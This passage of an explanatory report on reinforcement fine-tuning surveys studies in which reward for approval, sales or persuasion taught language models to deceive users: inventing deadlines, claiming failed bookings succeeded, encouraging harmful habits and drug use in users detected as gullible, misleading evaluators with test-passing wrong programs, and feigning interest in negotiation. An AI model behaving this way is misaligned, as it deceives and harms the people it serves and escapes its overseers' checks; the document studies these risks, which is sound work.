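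A rare tactic is hard to learn because training may never produce it and because the penalty works against it. Suppose the model can make a sale 90% of the time with an elaborate lie, telling the customer that another shopper has the last tent in their basket and that the price goes up at midnight. If the reference model produces this lie once in a million answers, the shop's training run of 12,000 answers has only a 1.2% chance of including it.

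Training could still reach the full lie in small steps. Suppose the reference model adds some vague urgency ("these are popular") in 1% of its answers, and those answers sell 60% of the time. One in a hundred of them also gives an invented stock figure, and these sell 75% of the time. One in a hundred of those goes on to the full story about the other shopper. At first, only the vague urgency appears often enough for training to reinforce it. As it becomes common, invented stock figures start to appear in the samples, and then the full lie does. Each step only has to be something the current model sometimes does and bring a slightly higher reward than the last. *DeepSeekMath* observes that a model's samples hardly differ from the starting model's early in training but diverge later, which makes such a path possible.

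Even when training moves in small steps, the penalty still compares the policy with the original reference model. At β = 0.05, the best policy tells the elaborate lie in about 0.3% of its answers, whatever path training takes. At β = 0.02, it does so in about 94%. The penalty also restricts the policy less if the trainer updates the reference model during training, as *DeepSeekMath* does in its iterative version of GRPO. Two rounds at β = 0.1, with the first round's policy as the reference model for the second, raise the share of answers that give the simple invented deadline from 1% to 36% and then to 97%, the same share as a single round at β = 0.05.

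A behaviour's rarity in the original model gives some protection, but how much depends on the penalty, the length of training and whether there is a gradual path to the behaviour. A path would be much harder for training to follow if its intermediate steps reduced sales, for example because a half-formed lie puts customers off.

### Does training create abilities or amplify them?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. They have mostly studied this with mathematics problems, measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only makes models use existing abilities more often, the trained model should solve clearly more problems than the original when each gets one attempt, and the original should catch up when both get many.

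Several results fit that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the answer its model gave most often but did not improve pass@k, and concluded that training had promoted correct answers the model could already produce. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that original models catch up with their trained versions at large *k*. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, and got right after training. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time.

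Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how little of a trained model's output they needed to reproduce its improvement. Training had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers had the original model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's top-ranked next token wherever it differed from the original's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35% of the improvement.

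A few words had a large effect because each one changed what the model wrote next. Answers with tokens borrowed from the trained model were nearly twice as long as the original model's. It also mattered which tokens were inserted. After the same opening word, the trained model's later choices added 5.2 percentage points to accuracy, while the original model's own top-ranked tokens, inserted by the same rule, added only 1.5. If sales talk works similarly, training might need to change only the few words where a reply turns towards an invented deadline, since the original model can already write the rest.

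Other evidence suggests that reward-based training can add abilities the original model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, with theory and experiments, that training a model on simple sub-tasks it can already solve lets it build complex solutions that were absent from the original. This resembles the shop's path of small steps. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies that the original did not have. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* itself reports a modest but real gain in reasoning after sustained training, along with a much larger effect from better formatting.

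Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has the ability only in a sense, and a researcher who stops at 256 attempts will probably count it as missing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, in which training sharpens what a model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The survey also mentions evidence that imitating a stronger model does expand what a model can solve. If so, examples may be the better way to teach a model something far beyond its abilities, and RFT's advantage is in finding which of its existing abilities earn reward.

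For the shop, amplification would be enough. Any capable language model can already write "this price ends tonight", whereas not every capable model can solve a hard competition problem. Training changes how often the model invents such a deadline. A shopper gets one reply rather than the best of 256, so a rise from 1% to 97% matters to that shopper just as much as it would if the ability were new.

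A discovered strategy is a way of scoring well that training reinforced even though no customer example contained it. The strategy need not be new to the world, or even to the model. If the amplification account is right, it came from the provider's model, and the customer's reward merely selected it.

### Why the upload reveals so little

A demonstration specifies every word of an answer, whereas a reward only ranks answers that the model writes later. If a shop rewards a model for purchases, the same rule applies to an honest pitch, an invented deadline and a tactic that nobody at the shop has imagined.

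Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives rough estimates of how much information a model gets from each kind of training. In supervised training, every token of an example provides information, so the total grows with the length of the text. In policy-gradient training, one score covers the whole answer, so a long answer provides about as little information as a short one. For answers thousands of tokens long, the company estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised training. One of its experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, the entire run supplied about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

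By the same estimate, the shop's 12,000 rollouts supply at most 12,000 bits, about as much as a page of plain text. The 500 honest dialogues would come to 150,000 words if they averaged 300 words each. A page is too short for a detailed manual of deceptive selling, but singling out something the model does in one answer out of a hundred takes fewer than seven bits, and the model fills in the words. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that people have used this kind of reasoning to argue that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already in the original model, and calls the method's success puzzling in that light. The estimate is rough and doesn't settle the dispute, since a series of small selections can add up, but it does explain how so little feedback can change a model's conduct.

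Most of those 12,000 bits aren't in the upload either. They are generated during training, when the model writes a pitch and the simulated customer accepts or refuses it. A reviewer who reads the shop's files beforehand sees the questions and the rule, but the outcome also depends on how often the reference model invents deadlines and how easily the simulated customer falls for them. If a more suspicious customer bought only 40% of the time when given an invented deadline, then by the formula the share of pitches that invent one would fall from 1% to about 0.14% at β = 0.05, with the same questions and reward of 1 for a sale.

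## What did models learn when rewarded for users' approval?

The camping shop's figures are invented, so they can only illustrate what training might do. The closest real experiments reward a model for pleasing the user. As a customer objective, approval sounds at least as harmless as sales, and many companies already collect it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained chatbots on simulated approval. The chatbots learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage people to take drugs.

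The study, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, is about developers that train their own models on user feedback, rather than customers that buy fine-tuning from a provider. The training still fits the definition of RFT.

### Simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They placed it in four settings:

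- In therapy talk, users discuss a problem such as gambling or drug use with a therapy chatbot.
- In booking assistance, users want a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and the chatbot's booking tool fails.
- In action advice, users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political questions, users ask about a contested topic in a way that reveals their own views.

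Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for these settings, spread over 28 narrower sub-environments.

Another language model stood in for the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. This was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct again, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini for action advice because they found Llama unrealistic there. In each round of training, the chatbot had 160 conversations. The researchers counted the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down, and discarded the rest.

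They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Many training methods need two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad, which is the form that thumbs come in. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it first measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the reference model:

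$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Apart from weights that balance the two groups, the loss is then

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(h - z)\big)\ \text{for a thumbs up}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - h)\big)\ \text{for a thumbs down}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $z$ estimates how far the whole policy has drifted, measured by the KL divergence. At the start $h$ and $z$ are both zero, so every answer has a loss of 0.5. Williams and colleagues used β = 0.1, so making a thumbs-up answer ten times as likely, or a thumbs-down answer a tenth as likely, lowers its loss to about 0.44 if $z$ stays near zero. The gains shrink as $h$ grows, which discourages extreme changes to any one answer.

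After each update, the model had new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They never showed the model an example of a lie or harmful advice.

### What earned high ratings

Before training, the model showed almost no problematic behaviour, apart from some in the action-advice conversations and a strong tendency to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training continued.

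With training, the chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences of users' plans in therapy conversations and began to encourage the plans. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asks whether she could take medicine from work and sell it to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot calls this a temporary loan and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

This is alarming, but it is weaker evidence for hidden misuse than it looks, because the researchers more or less wrote the goal into the grader. For the overspending topic, they told the simulated user that the person "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The model discovered the words and tactics itself, but a provider that read the grader would have seen the harmful preferences in plain English.

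The booking-assistance task is a better example of a harmless-looking reward. Its rating instructions said little more than that long, repetitive replies are bad and that the user doesn't like errors. When the original model admitted that a booking had failed, it got a lower rating. After training, the chatbot instead claimed that the booking had gone through, asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

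The chatbot's standing instructions did contain a hint that it could deceive users, since they stated that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. But the instructions also prohibited it from giving any ticket details unless the tool had worked, so it broke a written rule when it invented a successful booking. Nothing in the prompts or the grader asked it to deceive users, though they left it an opportunity to do so.

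In the action-advice scenario, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and many more of the simulated users went ahead with it. Those who did always had a good experience and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this unrealistic, along with a booking tool that always fails. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and their results can't be used to estimate how often it would.

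On political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme. The grader was again told that the user would prefer replies that matched their ideology.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem don't want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy-talk experiment with two kinds of user. Users they call "gameable" rated the chatbot highly for approving of the harmful habit, while the others rated it highly for advising against it. The prompts included notes on each user, in the style of a chatbot's memory, that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

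Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A spot check of ordinary conversations would therefore find mostly good advice. A small minority can be enough because the formula for the best policy sets the probabilities of responses to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, the ratings from the other 98% won't necessarily stop the model from giving that user harmful advice.

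The researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users whether a person who had never tried methamphetamine should try it. With no notes on the user, the model strongly advised against it. When they added two lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot and inclined to take its word as truth, the model enthusiastically recommended the drug.

A natural objection is that the word "gullible" gives the game away. In follow-up experiments, with half the users gameable, the researchers replaced it with other clues:

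- When the only difference was a fondness for red or blue, the model learned which colour went with which kind of user, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes. The researchers suspect that calling someone gullible had made the model more careful with them at first.
- When users differed only slightly in how they wrote, the model struggled to tell them apart from a single message but managed it over two turns.
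- When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the model had to work out the difference from the rest of the conversation. It often got this wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

On the most harmful topics, the share of conversations with gameable users that were harmful rose to 100%. The favourite-colour result matters because nobody would think to list a preference for red as a warning sign. Any detail that happens to correlate with generous ratings can trigger the behaviour, and a business that personalizes its chatbot puts many such details into its prompts.

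Williams and colleagues also asked the trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good rather than reconsidering it, and sometimes it planned to exploit the user's trust. In one test, only one of 20 replies advised against methamphetamine, although according to the notes thousands of doctors were certain it would kill this user. The researchers used an extreme prompt to press the model to explain its motives, and they warn that such reasoning may not reflect what actually produces an answer.

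### Safety data, filters and standard tests

The researchers expected they could fix much of this. They first mixed safety examples into every round of training, using two public collections in which people had compared better and worse replies. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before they could count as thumbs up. They tried four versions of this filter: a general question about harm, a long list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and one that turned the rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. For therapy conversations and political questions, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly harmless or borderline, but training on them still produced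 a model that often behaved harmfully.

In booking assistance, the filter backfired. It stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, often missed this, even though it was given the failed tool call and told that the user couldn't see it and that hiding an error counted as deception. Users would soon have discovered that a booking didn't exist, but they may never find out why they were talked out of a trip.

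The trained models also did well on standard tests. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the other whether its feedback on a poem or an argument becomes kinder when the user claims to like it. A third test measures how often a model completes sentences with toxic language. Training on approval often left the scores unchanged, even when every user was gameable. With 2% gameable users, the therapy model scored the same as the original. The safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy model much safer, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

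The behaviour spread beyond the exact training prompts. It appeared on topics the researchers had held back from training, and a model trained only on action advice also lied about failed bookings. The tests missed this behaviour because quiz questions and poems contain none of the cues that trigger it.

### Do other models learn the same things?

Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on three sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight family from Google, and problematic behaviour rose substantially in all three, including the largest, which has 27 billion weights. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings (all but booking assistance) and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. They made half the users gameable and measured how much more harmful each model became with those users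 than with the rest.

Harmful targeting emerged again, but it depended on the model and the setting. Larger models did less harm in therapy talk (the rank correlation between size and harm, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.84) but more harm in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). One trained model told an aspiring fashion model who was thinking of smoking to stay thin that she would be a fool not to try it.

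To find out why model size helped in one setting and hurt in another, the researchers changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. The correlation came close to the one in therapy talk only after they had also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but are also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. The prompt for a shop assistant chatbot is unlikely to include such a warning.

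Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which is closer to commercial RFT than KTO is. As Williams and colleagues used it, KTO picks the best ten of 160 conversations, so a single harmful reply can enter training if it is rated highly enough. GRPO compares a few answers to the same prompt, which gives more weight to what the model already does fairly often, so earlier safety training can limit harmful behavior. Two models of about 7 billion weights without safety training became as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, while chat versions of the same size showed little or no harm.

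It is hard to tell before training how well a model will resist becoming harmful. Three of the Qwen models initially treated the two kinds of user the same, but one of them, with 4 billion parameters, ended up more harmful than the two smallest. Samples from the models before this training barely predicted which would become harmful, and most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked did no better. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted the outcome well for action advice but not for therapy talk.

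Good behaviour could also earn high ratings. In both advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to be rated higher, and several of the larger models earned high ratings in therapy conversations while doing little harm. The camping shop's cheap tarpaulin was another example.

All these models date from 2023 or 2024, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Models' safety training and ability to read people have both improved a great deal since then, and this evidence suggests that those two changes could have opposite effects on the pattern.

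### Evidence from people

A reply that pleases a user simulated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct might not fool a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers usually train models on people's judgements with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the reward.

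Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to judge each answer. They also hired ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly, and nobody told them whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

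| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

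The evaluators approved of more outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The question-answering model made its wrong answers more convincing by inventing statistics, quoting selectively and making its arguments more consistent.

These question-answering results may not be valid. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious bugs in the code. The model that computed the reward was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The software also cut the passages for the model in training so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. A model that can't find the right answer can improve little except its persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran the experiment in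 the first row of the table, they found no evidence for the original claim. Carroll also co-led the study on simulated approval, so he had no obvious interest in refuting a result that supported his own. The three don't dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Their objections don't apply to the programming experiment, which is also the closer parallel to a customer's grader. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. One wrong program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.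 When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less. Training on a reward that imitated the evaluators' shortcuts therefore produced programs that exploited them, though the study was small, with only ten evaluators.

The largest real-world case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version.

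The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked like an improvement alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the ratings-based reward.

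The update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction. OpenAI therefore relied on users' approval both in training the model and in judging whether the training had gone well. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let such problems block a release.

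### From a developer's reward to a customer's

In all of these cases, a developer, or researchers in a developer's position, chose the reward. None of the cases shows a customer getting a manipulative model out of a commercial RFT service. But a customer could set up much the same training. The prompts would be its users' messages, and the grader would be a language model told to predict how satisfied each user would be. A small run could be enough, since Eshuijs and colleagues used 600 prompts with five answers to each. That makes 3,000 rollouts, a quarter of what the camping shop's run would produce.

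OpenAI combined several rewards, including some for safety and correctness, and one of them had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened it. A customer that supplies a single approval score has no such restraint unless the provider adds one or a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. But a provider that reads the grader's instructions could catch a customer who rewards a chatbot for affirming people's decision to overspend. It would have much less reason to stop a customer who tells the grader that users don't like errors, and if the ratings came from real users through an outside endpoint, there might be no instructions to read.

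## What did models learn when rewarded for selling and persuading?

Sales, votes and prices are easy to count, and they are closer to what a business or a campaign wants than a user's approval rating of a conversation. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) compared imitation and reward on the same task, years before anyone sold RFT. The study trained one negotiating model on examples, then trained a copy of it on the copy's own results.

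### Imitation and reward in bargaining

Lewis and colleagues, who worked mainly at Facebook, recruited people online to divide a few books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other. Each person was privately told how many points each item was worth to them, with the whole set worth 10. If two people failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations and trained a small neural network to imitate them.

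They then let a copy of this imitator negotiate with the original. After each conversation, they updated the copy much as GRPO does, but compared its score with its own recent average instead of a group's average. After every four of these updates, they added one based on the human conversations to keep the copy's English intelligible.

Two imitators scored about 5.5 points each when they negotiated with each other. The reward-trained copy beat the imitator 7.1 points to 4.2. A version that also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message won 8.3 to 4.2.

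Some of their tactics misled the other side. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which a model pretended to want a worthless item so that it could later concede it. In their example, the model earns points only for the two hats but starts by asking for everything except the ball. When the human refuses, it says that it needs the hats and the human can have the rest. The human accepts, and the model gets all 10 possible points. The version that planned ahead also tended to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. The researchers suggest that it learned from the human conversations that people rarely keep bargaining after those words.

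The people in the dataset were generally honest, according to Lewis and colleagues, so a model that imitates them gives deceptive messages a low probability even when those messages would score well. But the researchers don't report how often any of their models feigned interest, and their example comes from the version that planned ahead, so training on reward may not fully explain the behavior. Some people in the dataset may also have feigned interest, since it is an old bargaining ploy.

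With real people and without planning, the reward-trained model did worse than the imitator. It reached a deal in 67.3% of negotiations, compared with 76.5% for the imitator, and averaged 4.3 points, compared with 4.7. Models that were trained to score points, or that planned for them, tended to repeat the same demand in new words. Training had favored this tactic because the imitator, which served as the training partner, eventually gave in to it, but people walked away.

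A more recent study, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), used much larger models and measured honesty directly. It had a simulated buyer and seller haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Each had a limit price, and in some negotiations only one side knew both limits. GPT-5.2 then rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even at its own expense. A score of 2 meant that side kept quiet about its limit but did not mislead.

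Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than the other side. They rarely told outright lies but often misled. Misleading the other side gained them nothing, because the side that knew less usually got the better price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with profit as the reward, and in several training configurations the agents got better deals and became less honest. When the buyer and seller were trained together, the seller came out ahead, and the two sides gained less in total than the untrained agents had.

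This experiment closely resembles the camping shop case. The reward counted only money, and the model became less honest as it earned more. This doesn't show that the lies earned the extra money, because a model could become a tougher bargainer and less honest without either change causing the other.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the best-known study of training models to sell. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices good conduct. El and Zou trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics products, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. They always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024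 for testing.

The audience was GPT-4o-mini, which played 20 characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one message. El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on the message most characters preferred, and text feedback also trained it to predict the characters' thoughts. Both methods train on selected examples, unlike the reinforcement fine-tuning that providers sell, but the audience alone decided which examples to keep.

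GPT-4o checked test messages from before and after training for bad behaviour. It counted a sales pitch as misrepresentation if the pitch involved an unfair or deceptive practice of the kind US consumer law prohibits. It counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation, even if the figure was true, and charged phrases such as "take back" as populism.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
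|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
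| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most of the increases were small. El and Zou report that misrepresentation by Qwen rose 57.1% after rejection fine-tuning, which is an increase from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024. The exception is Llama on social media, where invented figures became less common even though the trained model won more likes.

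In one example of misrepresentation, a model's pitch for a watch case before training didn't mention what the case was made of. After training with text feedback, the pitch praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", which the product description did not mention, even though nobody had given the model an example of an invented material.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama after text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.26 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback raised them by 5.93 points and 14.0%. Sales were measured in head-to-head contests between the trained model and its untrained version, so the 6.3% increase means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests, where 50% would be a tie.

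For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but the gain comes from Llama after text feedback and both increases in harm come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. Llama after text feedback produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. The abstract's social-media figures can be compared with each other because they all come from Qwen after text feedback.

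The 14.0% increase is also fragile, because it comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches. In two checks, Llama's rate was 2.54% both before and after text feedback. In the other, it rose from 1.76% to 2.73%. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation after rejection fine-tuning, yet it won only 50.08% of its sales contests, so the misrepresentation can't have helped it sell much.

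El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose again for both models and both methods. The clearest increase was Llama's after text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%, and this time every check after training gave a higher rate than every check before it. Populism also rose, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Training for sales therefore seems to increase misrepresentation slightly in these models, while the other harms seem to depend more on the audience.

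People also preferred the trained model's pitches. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from Llama after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The statistical test assumes the 925 choices are independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value implies.

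More importantly, these choices can't show that dishonest pitches sell better. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented something, only one or two of the 49 did. People must have preferred the others for another reason, such as livelier writing.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Much larger experiments with people have tested political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a language model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers also used a language model, checked against professional fact-checkers, to judge the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims made by the persuading models.

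Researchers tried two ways of making the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B more persuasive. The first was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. For the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

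This scoring shows what a reward for persuasion selects from a model's ordinary replies, though it isn't RFT because it did not change the persuader's weights. Scoring raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. SFT raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion. With the scoring model, the small Llama became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

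Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, but once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no detectable difference. When they told the larger Llama to make things up, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of the scoring model, which gave higher scores to replies with more claims without checking whether the claims were true.

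A model can become less truthful even when lies bring no extra reward, which matters when judging a customer's reward. For example, if a shop rewarded sales and long feature lists sold more tents, its assistant might learn to list more features for every tent and get more of them wrong.

Scoring produced a smaller gain, averaging 0.63 points, in models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. Developers' own training can have a much larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so this comparison doesn't show whether a reward was responsible.

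Later work supports the idea that the amount of information matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because they could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human speed and message length.

### Sellers trained and judged on results

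Meta has used a reward of this kind in a product, an advertising tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The tool's first model learned from curated examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta also trained on how often people click on ads.

Advertisers on Facebook often run several texts with the same picture and target audience. Meta used the results to train a reward model that scores a text by how likely it is to attract clicks. It then trained the language model on those scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model. Meta also reduced the score for length because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

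Meta tested AdLlama with 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. It gave some of them AdLlama and the rest an imitation model trained only on examples. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view. They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers liked the suggestions.

This is strong evidence that reward can beat imitation at a commercial objective with real customers. It isn't evidence either way about honesty, because the analysis centres on clicks, views and the number of ads. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run and could edit them first, so someone who knew the product could catch a false claim before it ran. An assistant that talks directly to shoppers has no such check. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to reward purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.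 Meta rewarded clicks instead, so a text that earned a click and then disappointed the buyer still scored well.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained a model to sell by rewarding it only for its final profit. The model negotiates with several simulated buyers at once over similar products, and each buyer will take at most one. The buyers know the list prices but not the seller's costs, and the seller doesn't know how much each buyer values each product. It has too few messages to bargain with everyone at length, so it has to decide whom to talk to and what to offer.

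The trained seller learned to find out what buyers wanted and match them with suitable products. It made at least as much profit as far larger frontier models. Nobody had rewarded or demonstrated this matching, so the model discovered the strategy itself. As described, the strategy is a good one, because it increases sales by giving people something that suits them.

It is less clear whether the seller also bluffed. Liu and colleagues list measures of rule-breaking, profit and how well the seller matched products to buyers, but none of honesty. Their set-up may also have limited how much the seller could gain by lying. Each buyer's valuations stay fixed throughout a negotiation, so false praise shouldn't raise a product's value to the buyer, although lying about costs might still get the seller a better price.

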